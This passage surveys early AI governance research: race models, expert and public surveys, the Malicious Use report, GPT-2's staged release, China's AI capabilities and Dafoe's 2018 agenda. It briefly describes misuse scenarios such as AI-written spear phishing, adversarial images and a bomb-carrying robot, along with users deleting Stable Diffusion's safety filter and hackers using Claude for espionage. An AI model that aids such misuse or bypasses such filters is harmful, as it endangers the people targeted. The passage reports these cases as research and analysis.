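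Bostrom's conclusions depended on what a developer shares. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good if it revealed little else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. In his view, openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify a race. The effect of sharing code and scientific results depended on timing. If superintelligence was far off, anything published now would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so early openness would do little harm. In slides from January 2017, Bostrom (2017) recommended "openness for now" while creating the ability to stop sharing later. But as he acknowledged in the article, a developer who can stop sharing has made no credible promise to share the benefits, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

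In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement about openness both inside and outside the AI safety community, and said that many people justifiably feared concentrating the power to create general AI in a few hands. Bostrom's article mainly examines how openness affects racing, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder.

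### Policy goals for superintelligence

The race also appears in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), the first major paper that Bostrom wrote with the founders of GovAI. They drafted it in 2016 as *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* and had revised it by 2018. They asked what good policy would look like if superintelligence were coming this century, without arguing that it was.

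People disagree about what policy should achieve, and the three did not want to choose between ideologies. They used what they called a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a political view, and the arrow shows which way someone who holds it should move in the special circumstances of superintelligence. For example, an egalitarian and a libertarian give economic equality different weights today. If both have reason to give it more weight when machines produce enormous wealth, both have reason to support the same policy change, even though they still disagree about the right amount. The method gives general recommendations only if people with different ideologies should move in similar directions.

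Bostrom and colleagues treated a race as one of several possible failures of global coordination. Another would be the invention of a cheap weapon capable of destroying humanity. For such cases they proposed "conditional stabilization", meaning that if only drastic measures could prevent catastrophe, someone should be able to take them in time. These might include intensive global surveillance, suppression of dangerous knowledge, or the kind of singleton Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence*.

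Their goals for distributing the benefits start from the risk that superintelligence would pose to everyone. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear some of that risk, so fairness requires that she also get a share of the gains. Extreme growth would make this cheap. By their estimate, a world economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017 could give every person $40,000 a year using 5 percent of its output. They argued that in such a world it matters more that the rich give something than how much they give. The race model suggests another reason for sharing, although the paper argues mainly from fairness and insurance. Competitors who are sure of a good life even if they lose have less reason to fear a rival's victory, and are therefore less tempted to neglect safety.

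Some of these goals can conflict. Conditional stabilization may require giving one actor overwhelming power, but another goal is to avoid needless concentration of power. The prospect of a rival gaining that much power could also increase the enmity that makes races dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues left concrete policies to later work and did not claim that their list was complete. In *Notes on policy desiderata for superintelligent AI*, on the forum LessWrong, one reader could not tell how many of the key goals the three thought they had found, or why it was worth listing them so early.

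### The criticism of race rhetoric

By 2017 politicians were describing AI development as a race. China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that this kind of talk carried risks separate from those of an actual race. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. Stephen Cave worked at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, and Armstrong and colleagues had thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for discussing their race model in 2013.

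Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real competition, such as companies bidding for a small pool of researchers. But they worried that racing could encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. They considered how AI researchers could respond and how else AI development could be described to encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also argued that the idea of an "AI arms race" misrepresented the risks of AI and added new ones.

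The 2013 model helps explain how words could cause this damage. A government that expects its rival to rule the world after winning will see that victory as close to a catastrophe, which the model represents as high enmity. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 must cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, even though nobody's technology has changed.

Developers' expectations of each other can matter even when they aren't hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simplified game in which each of two developers is always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn 59 each. Before allowing for disaster, an unsafe developer earns 121.6 against a safe rival, who gets only 5.4, and two unsafe developers earn 68 each. An unsafe developer has a probability p of losing its earnings in a disaster. If p is below about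 0.52, both developers are unsafe, and if it is above about 0.92, both are safe. In between, each does best by copying the other, so it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe. Talk of an inevitable race could lead developers there to be unsafe, and a believable promise of safety could have the opposite effect.

This game also shows that a race can be dangerous without harming outsiders. At p = 0.5, both developers choose a 50% chance of their own ruin. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of safe and unsafe developers, likewise placed the risk on the unsafe developer alone.

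*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because it raises several risks, its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and it makes opponents more likely to race too. Supporters of racing often disagree, treating the pace of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

### Later models of close races

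In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Dafoe qualified the 2013 model's implication that a larger lead is always safer. They modeled two states racing to deploy a risky technology, whose knowledge grows over time, so either can wait until it understands the technology better. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard deploys the risky technology only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. When hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles on an unsafe version because it has little chance otherwise, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

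In the same model, technical progress that makes a dangerous technology somewhat safer can lead a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have waited, which can cancel the benefit or even increase the total risk. Large enough safety improvements still reduce the total risk. Higher enmity never reduces the risk in this model or the original one.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also revised the findings about information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which allowed for races in which a small lead makes victory only slightly more likely. When capabilities are revealed in such races, rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. In the 2013 model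 any lead guarantees victory, so the newer result limits the older warning about information more than it contradicts it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also noted that, under secrecy, a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

Whether governments should want laboratories to disclose their progress therefore depends partly on how much advantage a small lead gives. Someone who expects the kind of sudden takeoff Bostrom described has more reason to fear disclosure than someone who, like Christiano, expects new technology to spread quickly.

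*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how sharing can also be part of a bargain. The leader shares some technical discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue a particular technology. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of winning are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

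*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe would harm both players whichever of them caused it. A player deciding whether to move first or let its rival do so faces the same loss either way, so the loss cancels out and both race as if the danger did not exist, however large it is. In the 2013 model the loss doesn't cancel, because a team's own precautions change the chance of disaster. The models differ in whether a developer believes that its own restraint makes the world safer or merely lets someone else take the same risk.

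In September 2026 Dario Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models his proposal with two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full racing. In the model, the risk grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patience about future rewards all favour slowing down together. But when the hazard rises linearly with that gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

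## First studies of experts, the public, China and malicious use, 2017–2019

The race models depended on quantities that nobody could measure in 2017, but ordinary social science could address simpler questions. Between 2016 and early 2019, GovAI's members and their collaborators asked machine-learning specialists when they expected machines to match people, asked the public whom it trusted with AI, and compared China's resources with America's. They did some of this work before Dafoe organized such questions in his 2018 agenda.

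### What machine-learning researchers expected

Until then, forecasts of advanced AI had come from small groups with mixed expertise. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive around 2040 to 2050. But only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, as Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

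*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues including Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, surveyed a better-defined group, the researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. In May and June 2016 the team contacted 1,634 of these researchers, and 352 (21 percent) replied.

Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance of such machines would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve put the chance at 10 percent within nine years and 50 percent within 45 years, or by about 2061.

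A smaller set of respondents instead estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50 percent chance of this happening within 122 years, by about 2138, which was 77 years later than the date for tasks. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation is made up of tasks and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. A government planning for AI would therefore have received very different forecasts from the same profession, depending on whether it asked about tasks or occupations.

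Smaller changes in wording also affected the forecasts, which were earlier when the question fixed a probability and asked for the year than when it fixed a year and asked for the probability. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

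When respondents were asked whether such machines would be good for humanity, their median estimates were a 25 percent chance of a good outcome, 20 percent of an extremely good one, 10 percent of a bad one and 5 percent of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. They doubted the fast takeoff that Bostrom had described, giving a median chance of 10 percent that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence.

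The survey also asked about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70 percent of the machine-learning researchers surveyed thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

The response rate was 21 percent, so the people who replied might have been unusual. Grace and colleagues left the subject of the survey out of their invitation so that people with strong views would be no more likely to answer, and they compared respondents with a sample of those who had not replied. They described the differences as small, but the non-respondents averaged about 4,500 citations, against about 2,700 for respondents, and had roughly two and a half more years in the field. These differences probably had little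 effect on the forecast dates, since neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's forecast, but their effect on the answers about danger is less clear.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Baobao Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported that researchers surveyed in late 2019 again gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by about 2060, and that newly contacted researchers held much the same views as those surveyed in 2016. In the much larger survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers expected machines to be able to do all tasks considerably sooner than earlier surveys had forecast, but still expected the automation of all occupations to come much later.

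Grace and colleagues had also asked about 32 narrower milestones so that others could later check the forecasters' accuracy. Respondents expected machines to reach 20 of them within ten years, by 2026. Some forecasts were too late and others too early. Respondents expected a machine to write a high-school history essay worth a high grade by 2026, but chatbots could do it by 2023. They did not expect a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, until about 2050. By 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is for school pupils but is still very hard. Respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as quickly as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none could. The dates have proved inaccurate, especially for language and mathematics,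 but the findings about how much experts disagree and how much their answers depend on the question have held up better.

### How people might misuse AI

In 2016 Amodei and his co-authors left deliberate abuse of AI to other researchers. In February 2017 specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism discussed it at a workshop at Oxford. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the resulting report, came out a year later with 26 authors, including Amodei. It examined what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. It excluded mass unemployment and a "race to the bottom" on safety, because these could happen without anyone intending harm. Misuse later became one of the field's standard categories of risk.

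In the report, Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI would expand existing threats by lowering the cost of attacks. A criminal who sends the same fraudulent email to a million people deceives very few of them. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague, works much better but takes skilled labour. Attackers therefore have to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the message to each one. If AI can do the research and writing, they can do both, and people who were not worth the effort before become worth attacking.

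They also expected new threats. Software might steer every drone in a swarm too large for any team of people to control, and a speech system can learn to imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, which most people can't do. Attackers can also exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. For example, someone could make a driverless car misread a stop sign by changing a few pixels in its image, even though any person would still recognise the sign.

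Finally, Brundage and colleagues expected the typical attack to become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace, and to exploit flaws in AI systems more often. They also thought people might be more willing to kill if they could send a machine, because they would not have to be present or look at the victim.

The report applies this analysis to digital, physical and political security. Digital attacks include automated hacking and fraud. Physical attacks use drones or other machines to hurt people, and political attacks include mass surveillance, fabricated videos and propaganda tailored to individual voters. In one of the report's short fictional scenarios, somebody buys an ordinary cleaning robot in Potsdam with cash and hides a bomb in it. The robot enters the car park of a government ministry at night, follows the ministry's own cleaning robots inside and spends the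 next day sweeping corridors. When it recognises the finance minister's face, it drives towards her and explodes. The police have no way to find the buyer because shops in the area sell several hundred of the robots every week.

The recommendations are less dramatic:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously and warn the relevant people when they foresee it.
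- The field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of such problems, above all computer security.
- More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

One practice Brundage and colleagues wanted to borrow was red teaming, in which an organisation asks experts to attack its own systems to find weaknesses before others do. Their most contentious suggestion concerned publication. Machine-learning researchers normally put their papers and often their code online, and they asked whether researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks before publishing, share some results only with trusted organisations, or let customers use a system through a central provider without getting a copy. They presented these as questions for research, and warned that companies should not use fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

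More than fifty news outlets covered the report, by Dafoe's count. Brundage and colleagues admitted that its evidence was thin. They knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, so they relied on demonstrations by security researchers, such as an automated system that wrote tweets tailored to each target's interests and got many people to click on its links. They did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, and they disagreed among themselves on many points.

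Five years later, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) could cite real cases of misuse in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. People were using AI to automate fraud, help write malware and make pornographic images of others without their consent, and the Chinese government was using it to persecute the Uyghurs. The digital and political parts of the 2018 analysis therefore held up well. In the physical domain, Anderljung and Hazell's examples of autonomous weapons came from battlefields, and they still described use by terrorists or other non-state groups as something that might happen soon.

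### GPT-2 and the dispute over openness

A year after the report, OpenAI tried out some of these ideas about publication. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns from data. OpenAI published only the smallest, with 124 million. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse.

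*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained what OpenAI did next. Brundage and Clark, two of its authors, had also worked on the malicious use report. OpenAI released a model of 355 million parameters in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model nine months after the announcement. Before each release, its staff looked at how people were using the smaller versions. OpenAI also gave four outside institutions early access to study particular questions, such as how terrorists might use the model and whether people or software could recognise text it had generated.

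*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the staged release of GPT-2 set off a debate, although some researchers still recommend the method. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and of making it harder for academics to check its claims. They also had reason to doubt that withholding the model would work, because OpenAI had already described how it was built. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that determined people could copy GPT-2 whatever OpenAI decided.

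Delay could be useful even if secrecy could not last. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to give researchers time to test for bias and society time to get used to such models. Some other developers also became more careful. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their own text generator in steps, and the company Hugging Face withheld some of its models.

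OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2. Its staff watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They saw some people discuss using the model for harm, but almost none of them seemed able to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The staff believed press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have drawn some attention to the uses it feared.

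It is unclear whether the delay prevented harm during those nine months or whether GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals. Solaiman and colleagues gave some support to the second possibility, writing that producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision. They also admitted that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminal groups, which were the most likely to have the skill and motive to misuse the model.

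The experiment also raised the question of who should choose the outsiders who test a model early. A researcher who depends on a company for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the testers.

Staged release also works only while the developer keeps control of the model. Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) leaked after 12 days. Users of early versions could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

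The idea of a central provider lasted better. By 2023 OpenAI sold access to a much more capable language model for a fifth of a cent per 750 words, without giving customers a copy. This lets a company filter requests and close abusers' accounts, but it does not keep every attacker out. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running their own copy.

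Anderljung and Hazell, at GovAI, set out the dispute more clearly. Any restriction on a model prevents both harmful and good uses, and may well prevent more good ones than harmful ones. They argued that a restriction is justified when the possible harm is great, other measures are not enough and there is a way to target the dangerous capability. Sometimes it is better to restrict something other than AI. For example, a person who uses AI to design a poison still needs the ingredients, and governments already control the sale of many of them.

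### China's share of the world's AI capabilities

Much of the talk about an AI race concerned China. In July 2017, its central government, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at GovAI, thought Western accounts of the plan contained several mistakes. Ding (2018) wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream* to correct them, using Chinese policy documents, some of which he had translated himself.

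| Common belief | What Ding found |
|---|---|
| China's AI planning began with the State Council's plan | Local governments and companies were already making plans, and much of the national plan came from earlier science policy |
| The central government directs everything | Ministries, companies, universities and local governments all pursue their own interests |
| China is winning an AI arms race | China's AI capabilities were about half of America's |
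| Hardly anyone in China discusses AI ethics or safety | Serious discussion was emerging, including a book from the research institute of the technology company Tencent that called for strong regulation |

The city of Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry a month before the national plan appeared. Ding also found that economic growth was the main immediate reason for China's interest in AI, though he took its military ambitions seriously.

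The third row of the table is based on an index that Ding built. He identified four things that drive progress in AI: hardware, data, research on algorithms, and a commercial industry. For each, he looked for measures with reliable figures for both countries, and expressed each country's figure as a share of the world total. A country's overall score, from 0 to 100, is therefore an estimate of its share of the world's AI capabilities. The United States scored 33 and China 17.

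China was behind on everything except data. Many commentators believed that its lead in data would outweigh the rest, and Ding used the index to test this. For the two countries to score equally, data would have to count for more than four times as much as each of the other three factors, or more than 57 percent of the index. He also doubted that China's lead in data was secure, because China had a new data protection law and its restrictions on moving data across borders made it harder to pool data with other countries.

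Ding called the index a first estimate and told readers to pay more attention to the relative sizes of the scores than to the exact numbers. The index depends heavily on which measures he could find and how he weighted them. It also measures a country's resources for AI, not the quality of its AI systems. Axios missed this distinction when it reported the findings in *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018). Ding told Axios that some of the rhetoric about China's progress was "overblown". If Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were right that talk of a race could make a race more dangerous, an accurate comparison was useful even if it was rough.

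The ratio of one half no longer describes the two countries' best models. According to Futurism's account of Stanford's 2026 report on AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and in March 2026 the American lead on a widely used ranking was 2.7 percent. But private investment in AI in 2025 was $258.9 billion in the United States, about 21 times China's $12.4 billion. These figures leave out public money, which Ding had shown to be important in China, but they still support his decision to look at each driver separately, because a country can be nearly level on one and far behind on another.

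Ding later moved away from asking who has the best technology. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argued that a technology with so many uses most benefits a country that can spread it through its whole economy. He thought China was weak at this, partly because its businesses had been slow to adopt earlier information technology. His early correction of the idea that China was winning has therefore held up in this respect, although his numbers need replacing.

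### What Americans thought in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe wanted to know what American voters thought about AI, since politicians who regulate it or respond to talk of a race usually pay some attention to voters. In June 2018 the polling company YouGov questioned 2,387 people for them and narrowed these to a sample of 2,000 that resembled the adult population, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). Zhang and Dafoe (2019) published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*.

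After reading a short description of AI, 41 percent of respondents supported developing it, 22 percent opposed it, and most of the rest took neither side. Support was 57 percent among college graduates, compared with 29 percent among people with a high school education or less. It was also higher among men and people with large incomes. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people whose jobs were easier to automate might be less enthusiastic.

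A much larger majority, 82 percent, agreed that AI and robots need careful management, close to the 88 percent who agreed with a similar statement in the European Union. This result is weaker than it looks, because few people would disagree that a powerful new technology needs careful management. Respondents did not have to consider any rule or what they might give up for one.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked about 13 problems that governments and technology companies might have to manage. Each respondent saw five of them, chosen at random, and said how important each was and how likely it was to affect many people within ten years. These four came out highest on the two measures together:

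- surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties
- fake and harmful content online
- cyberattacks that use AI
- threats to the privacy of personal data

Three of the four had also featured in the report on malicious use. Zhang and Dafoe noted that the news media were covering all of them heavily at the time. Respondents put the alignment problem in the middle of the list and a failure of critical AI systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity near the bottom. Zhang and Dafoe thought respondents had ranked this failure low because it seemed unlikely.

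The same caution applies to the public's forecasts. The median respondent gave a 54 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 had given a 10 percent chance of it by 2025, although their definition was more demanding. Thirty-four percent of the public expected the result for humanity to be bad or extremely bad, and 26 percent expected it to be good or extremely good. But in another part of the survey, respondents gave 15 possible global disasters such high probabilities that, if they were right, about eight would happen within ten years. People who answer this way are probably expressing general worry more than estimating a probability.

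No institution was widely trusted. Half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and 49 percent had as much in the US military. To manage AI in the public interest, 41 percent trusted technology companies and 26 percent trusted the federal government. Facebook was the least trusted. These answers complicated GovAI's work, because the public wanted AI to be managed carefully but had little faith in the government, which would have to do much of the managing. Dafoe and others later surveyed 524 AI researchers, whose preferences were somewhat different and who expressed high trust in international and scientific organisations.

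The survey also included an experiment on the rhetoric that had worried Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a nationalist argument for staying ahead. Others read a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or an appeal to use AI for the good of all people. The warning slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI. The nationalist argument and the appeal to common humanity had no detectable effect on what people wanted. This is mildly reassuring, but one short article is a weak test of what years of speeches might do. Because all respondents had read that a race was under way, the experiment also could not measure the effect of that message.

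On average, respondents leaned towards both more military investment and more cooperation with China. They also overrated China relative to the United States. About 52 percent rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 percent said the same of American research. A few months earlier, Ding had estimated China's capabilities at half of America's.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a later conference paper by Zhang and Dafoe, reported the results on the 13 problems and on trust in institutions. They had described their findings as more suggestive than conclusive, and people answered their questions more than four years before ChatGPT made AI part of ordinary life. Opinion seems to have become warier since then. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing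 use of AI, while only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Pew asked a different question, so the two surveys can't show exactly how far opinion has moved, but the 41 percent in favour that Zhang and Dafoe found is no longer a reliable guide to current opinion.

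## The 2018 research agenda

By the summer of 2018 Dafoe's group had studied expert forecasts, malicious use and Chinese policy, but had not published an account of how such projects fitted together or what was missing. Dafoe had been drafting one since July 2017 and released version 1.0 of *AI Governance* on 27 August 2018. The 53-page document consists largely of questions. Dafoe described it as an introduction for newcomers, who might need several months to get up to speed. He warned that it was dense, incomplete and in places beyond his own expertise, and asked readers to email suggestions for later versions. He thanked, among others, Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation was funding part of the group's work.

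### Definition, focus and audience

Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions that make people as likely as possible to develop and use advanced AI beneficially. By advanced AI he meant systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, whether or not they had general intelligence. He suggested that AI safety and AI governance could together cover all the work needed to build beneficial AI. Safety researchers would develop the techniques, and governance researchers would try to ensure that the people building AI had the right goals and incentives, as well as enough time, training and resources.

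In the 2018 research agenda, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that in a year's time a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could reach superhuman ability within six to 24 months in fields such as hacking, persuasion, military strategy or AI research itself. Nobody knows which ability will arrive first or how hard it will be to make the systems safe. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out in advance how to advise the laboratory and governments, and which international arrangements would keep them from racing. He saw AI governance as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

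Dafoe focused on extreme risks and said he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, including many effective altruists. He did not claim that extreme outcomes were likely, or even that they were the most important. He focused on risks because people often have to anticipate them earlier than opportunities, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

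This focus makes the agenda a poor guide to AI policy as a whole. It has almost nothing useful for someone trying to stop a bank's lending software from discriminating. But other people were already working on such problems. Brundage, in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, estimated that less than 10 percent of AI policy work dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later.

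Dafoe also defined "transformative AI" more broadly than Karnofsky, who had reserved the term for AI that would bring changes at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe used it for advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, because the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He admitted that a broader definition might draw attention away from the largest effects.

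### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe called one possible catastrophe "robust totalitarianism", meaning a dictatorship that its people could hardly resist or remove. A government could use cameras, digital records, lie detection and tailored propaganda to find opponents and break up their groups. Dictators have always needed soldiers willing to obey them, and autonomous weapons would also remove that check. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens.

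AI could also lead to war between great powers. Nuclear-armed states deter one another partly by hiding missiles on submarines, which could strike back after any attack. In the same interview Dafoe said that AI might reveal most of these submarines by analysing satellite images and data from undersea sensors. A great power that expected a rival to gain such an advantage might attack first. AI might also make a crisis escalate faster than people could manage and start a war that nobody wanted. Dafoe thought some of this might be possible with the AI of 2017 if governments added more data, sensors and computing power, so the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence.

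The third source was the alignment problem. Dafoe accepted Bostrom's view that superhuman AI with the wrong goals could cause human extinction and argued that racing would make this much more likely because safety measures probably take time and money.

The last source, "value erosion from competition", is the hardest to picture because it can happen without a war, dictator or malfunction. Each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately cares about and what keeps it competitive. Suppose the citizens of one country want human judges and teachers, while a rival country gives these jobs to cheaper, faster machines. If the first country falls behind, it may give up its human judges, and later its teachers. It might survive the competition but keep little of what its people wanted to protect.

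Dafoe thought the right institutions were plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. This is easier to accept for war and value erosion, which arise from how actors treat one another, than for misalignment. If nobody can work out how to align a superhuman system, institutions can only stop people from building one, perhaps for a very long time. An institution strong enough to do that might itself become totalitarian. Dafoe saw this danger and asked how to design a world authority that would not become tyrannical.

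### Three research clusters

He divided the research into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a new city. Studying the *technical landscape* is like finding out the price and strength of steel. Studying *AI politics* is like asking what developers, residents and businesses each want, and how they might harm one another or cooperate. Studying *ideal governance* is like drawing up a master plan for the best city they could agree to build.

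The technical cluster begins with the question of whether progress will be sudden and broad. If most important abilities arrive at once, research on the order in which they will appear is largely wasted. Dafoe illustrated one way this could happen with a simple formula:

f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

Here progress depends entirely on the scarcest of three inputs: algorithms, computing power and data. If the computing power and data are available but the right algorithm is missing, there is no progress. When somebody finds the algorithm, progress jumps immediately because the other inputs are already there. Dafoe called such an unused reserve an "overhang". He told Wiblin and Harris that a developer who had trained one general AI system might be able to run 10 million copies of it on the same computers, since training takes far more computing power than running the finished system.

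Other technical questions were easier to study. Dafoe asked how computing power, talent, data and money turn into progress, and which countries and companies have them. He also asked what outsiders should watch for. A good warning sign, he wrote, almost always appears when an important event is near, almost never appears otherwise, and is hard to fake.

In the politics cluster, Dafoe asked whether AI would make totalitarian governments more capable and durable, and how countries would respond to mass unemployment. He also asked whether AI favoured large incumbents so strongly that a few companies would capture most of its profits. Better services attract more customers, who supply more data, which improves the services further. Governments that feared being shut out might protect and subsidise national champions, a policy Dafoe called "AI nationalism".

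Under ideal governance, Dafoe asked which values different groups share and which institutions could assure powerful countries that an agreement would protect their interests. He thought the principles of security and autonomy conflicted. Preventing disaster might require central control over AI development or close surveillance of AI projects, but people and countries also want freedom and sovereignty. He therefore looked for arrangements that would prevent catastrophe while limiting both as little as possible.

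Dafoe called the third cluster "AI governance" in undated slides from his time at Yale, titled *Governing the AI Revolution*, and still used that name in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published in May 2018. By August he had renamed it "ideal governance" and was using "AI governance" for the whole field.

### The cost of safety

How much governance the world needs depends partly on how hard it is to make AI safe. Dafoe described this difficulty using a "safety production function". In economics, a production function relates inputs, such as labour and machines, to output, such as cars. Dafoe's version relates inputs such as money, computing power, talent and testing time to the safety of an AI system. He also counted as inputs restrictions on what the finished system can do and norms that encourage staff to report risks.

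He then set out the range of views about how much safety would cost, as a share of the cost of developing the system:

- Easy: developers can reliably prevent a catastrophe for 1 to 10 percent of development costs.
- Medium: safety costs perhaps 10 to 100 percent, and is a serious challenge, as it is for nuclear power plants.
- Hard or near impossible: safety costs more than 100 percent, possibly much more, and is like building a spacecraft for a moon landing without ever having done a test launch.

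He added "we don't know" as a fourth view. Safety work can take money, time or other scarce resources. An example can show why the differences matter. Suppose a laboratory needs 24 months to build a system and is six months ahead of its only rival. It can start the safety work only when the system is finished, and the rival skips that work.

| Cost of safety | Delay for the leader | When the rival deploys | Institutions that might be enough |
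|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About five weeks | Nearly five months after the leader | Shared standards and liability for harm |
| 50% | One year | Six months before the leader | Binding rules for both laboratories, with inspections |
| 200% | Four years | Three and a half years before the leader | A lasting agreement among all capable developers, or international control |

In the first case, the leader can be careful without help. In the second, its care achieves little unless someone also restrains the rival. In the third, even an agreement between the two laboratories would probably fail, because other developers could catch up during the four years. Dafoe reached the same general conclusion, that the world can probably manage without radical new institutions if safety reduces performance only a little and slightly better performance brings little extra profit or power. If either the loss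 of performance or the reward is large, the world may need such institutions.

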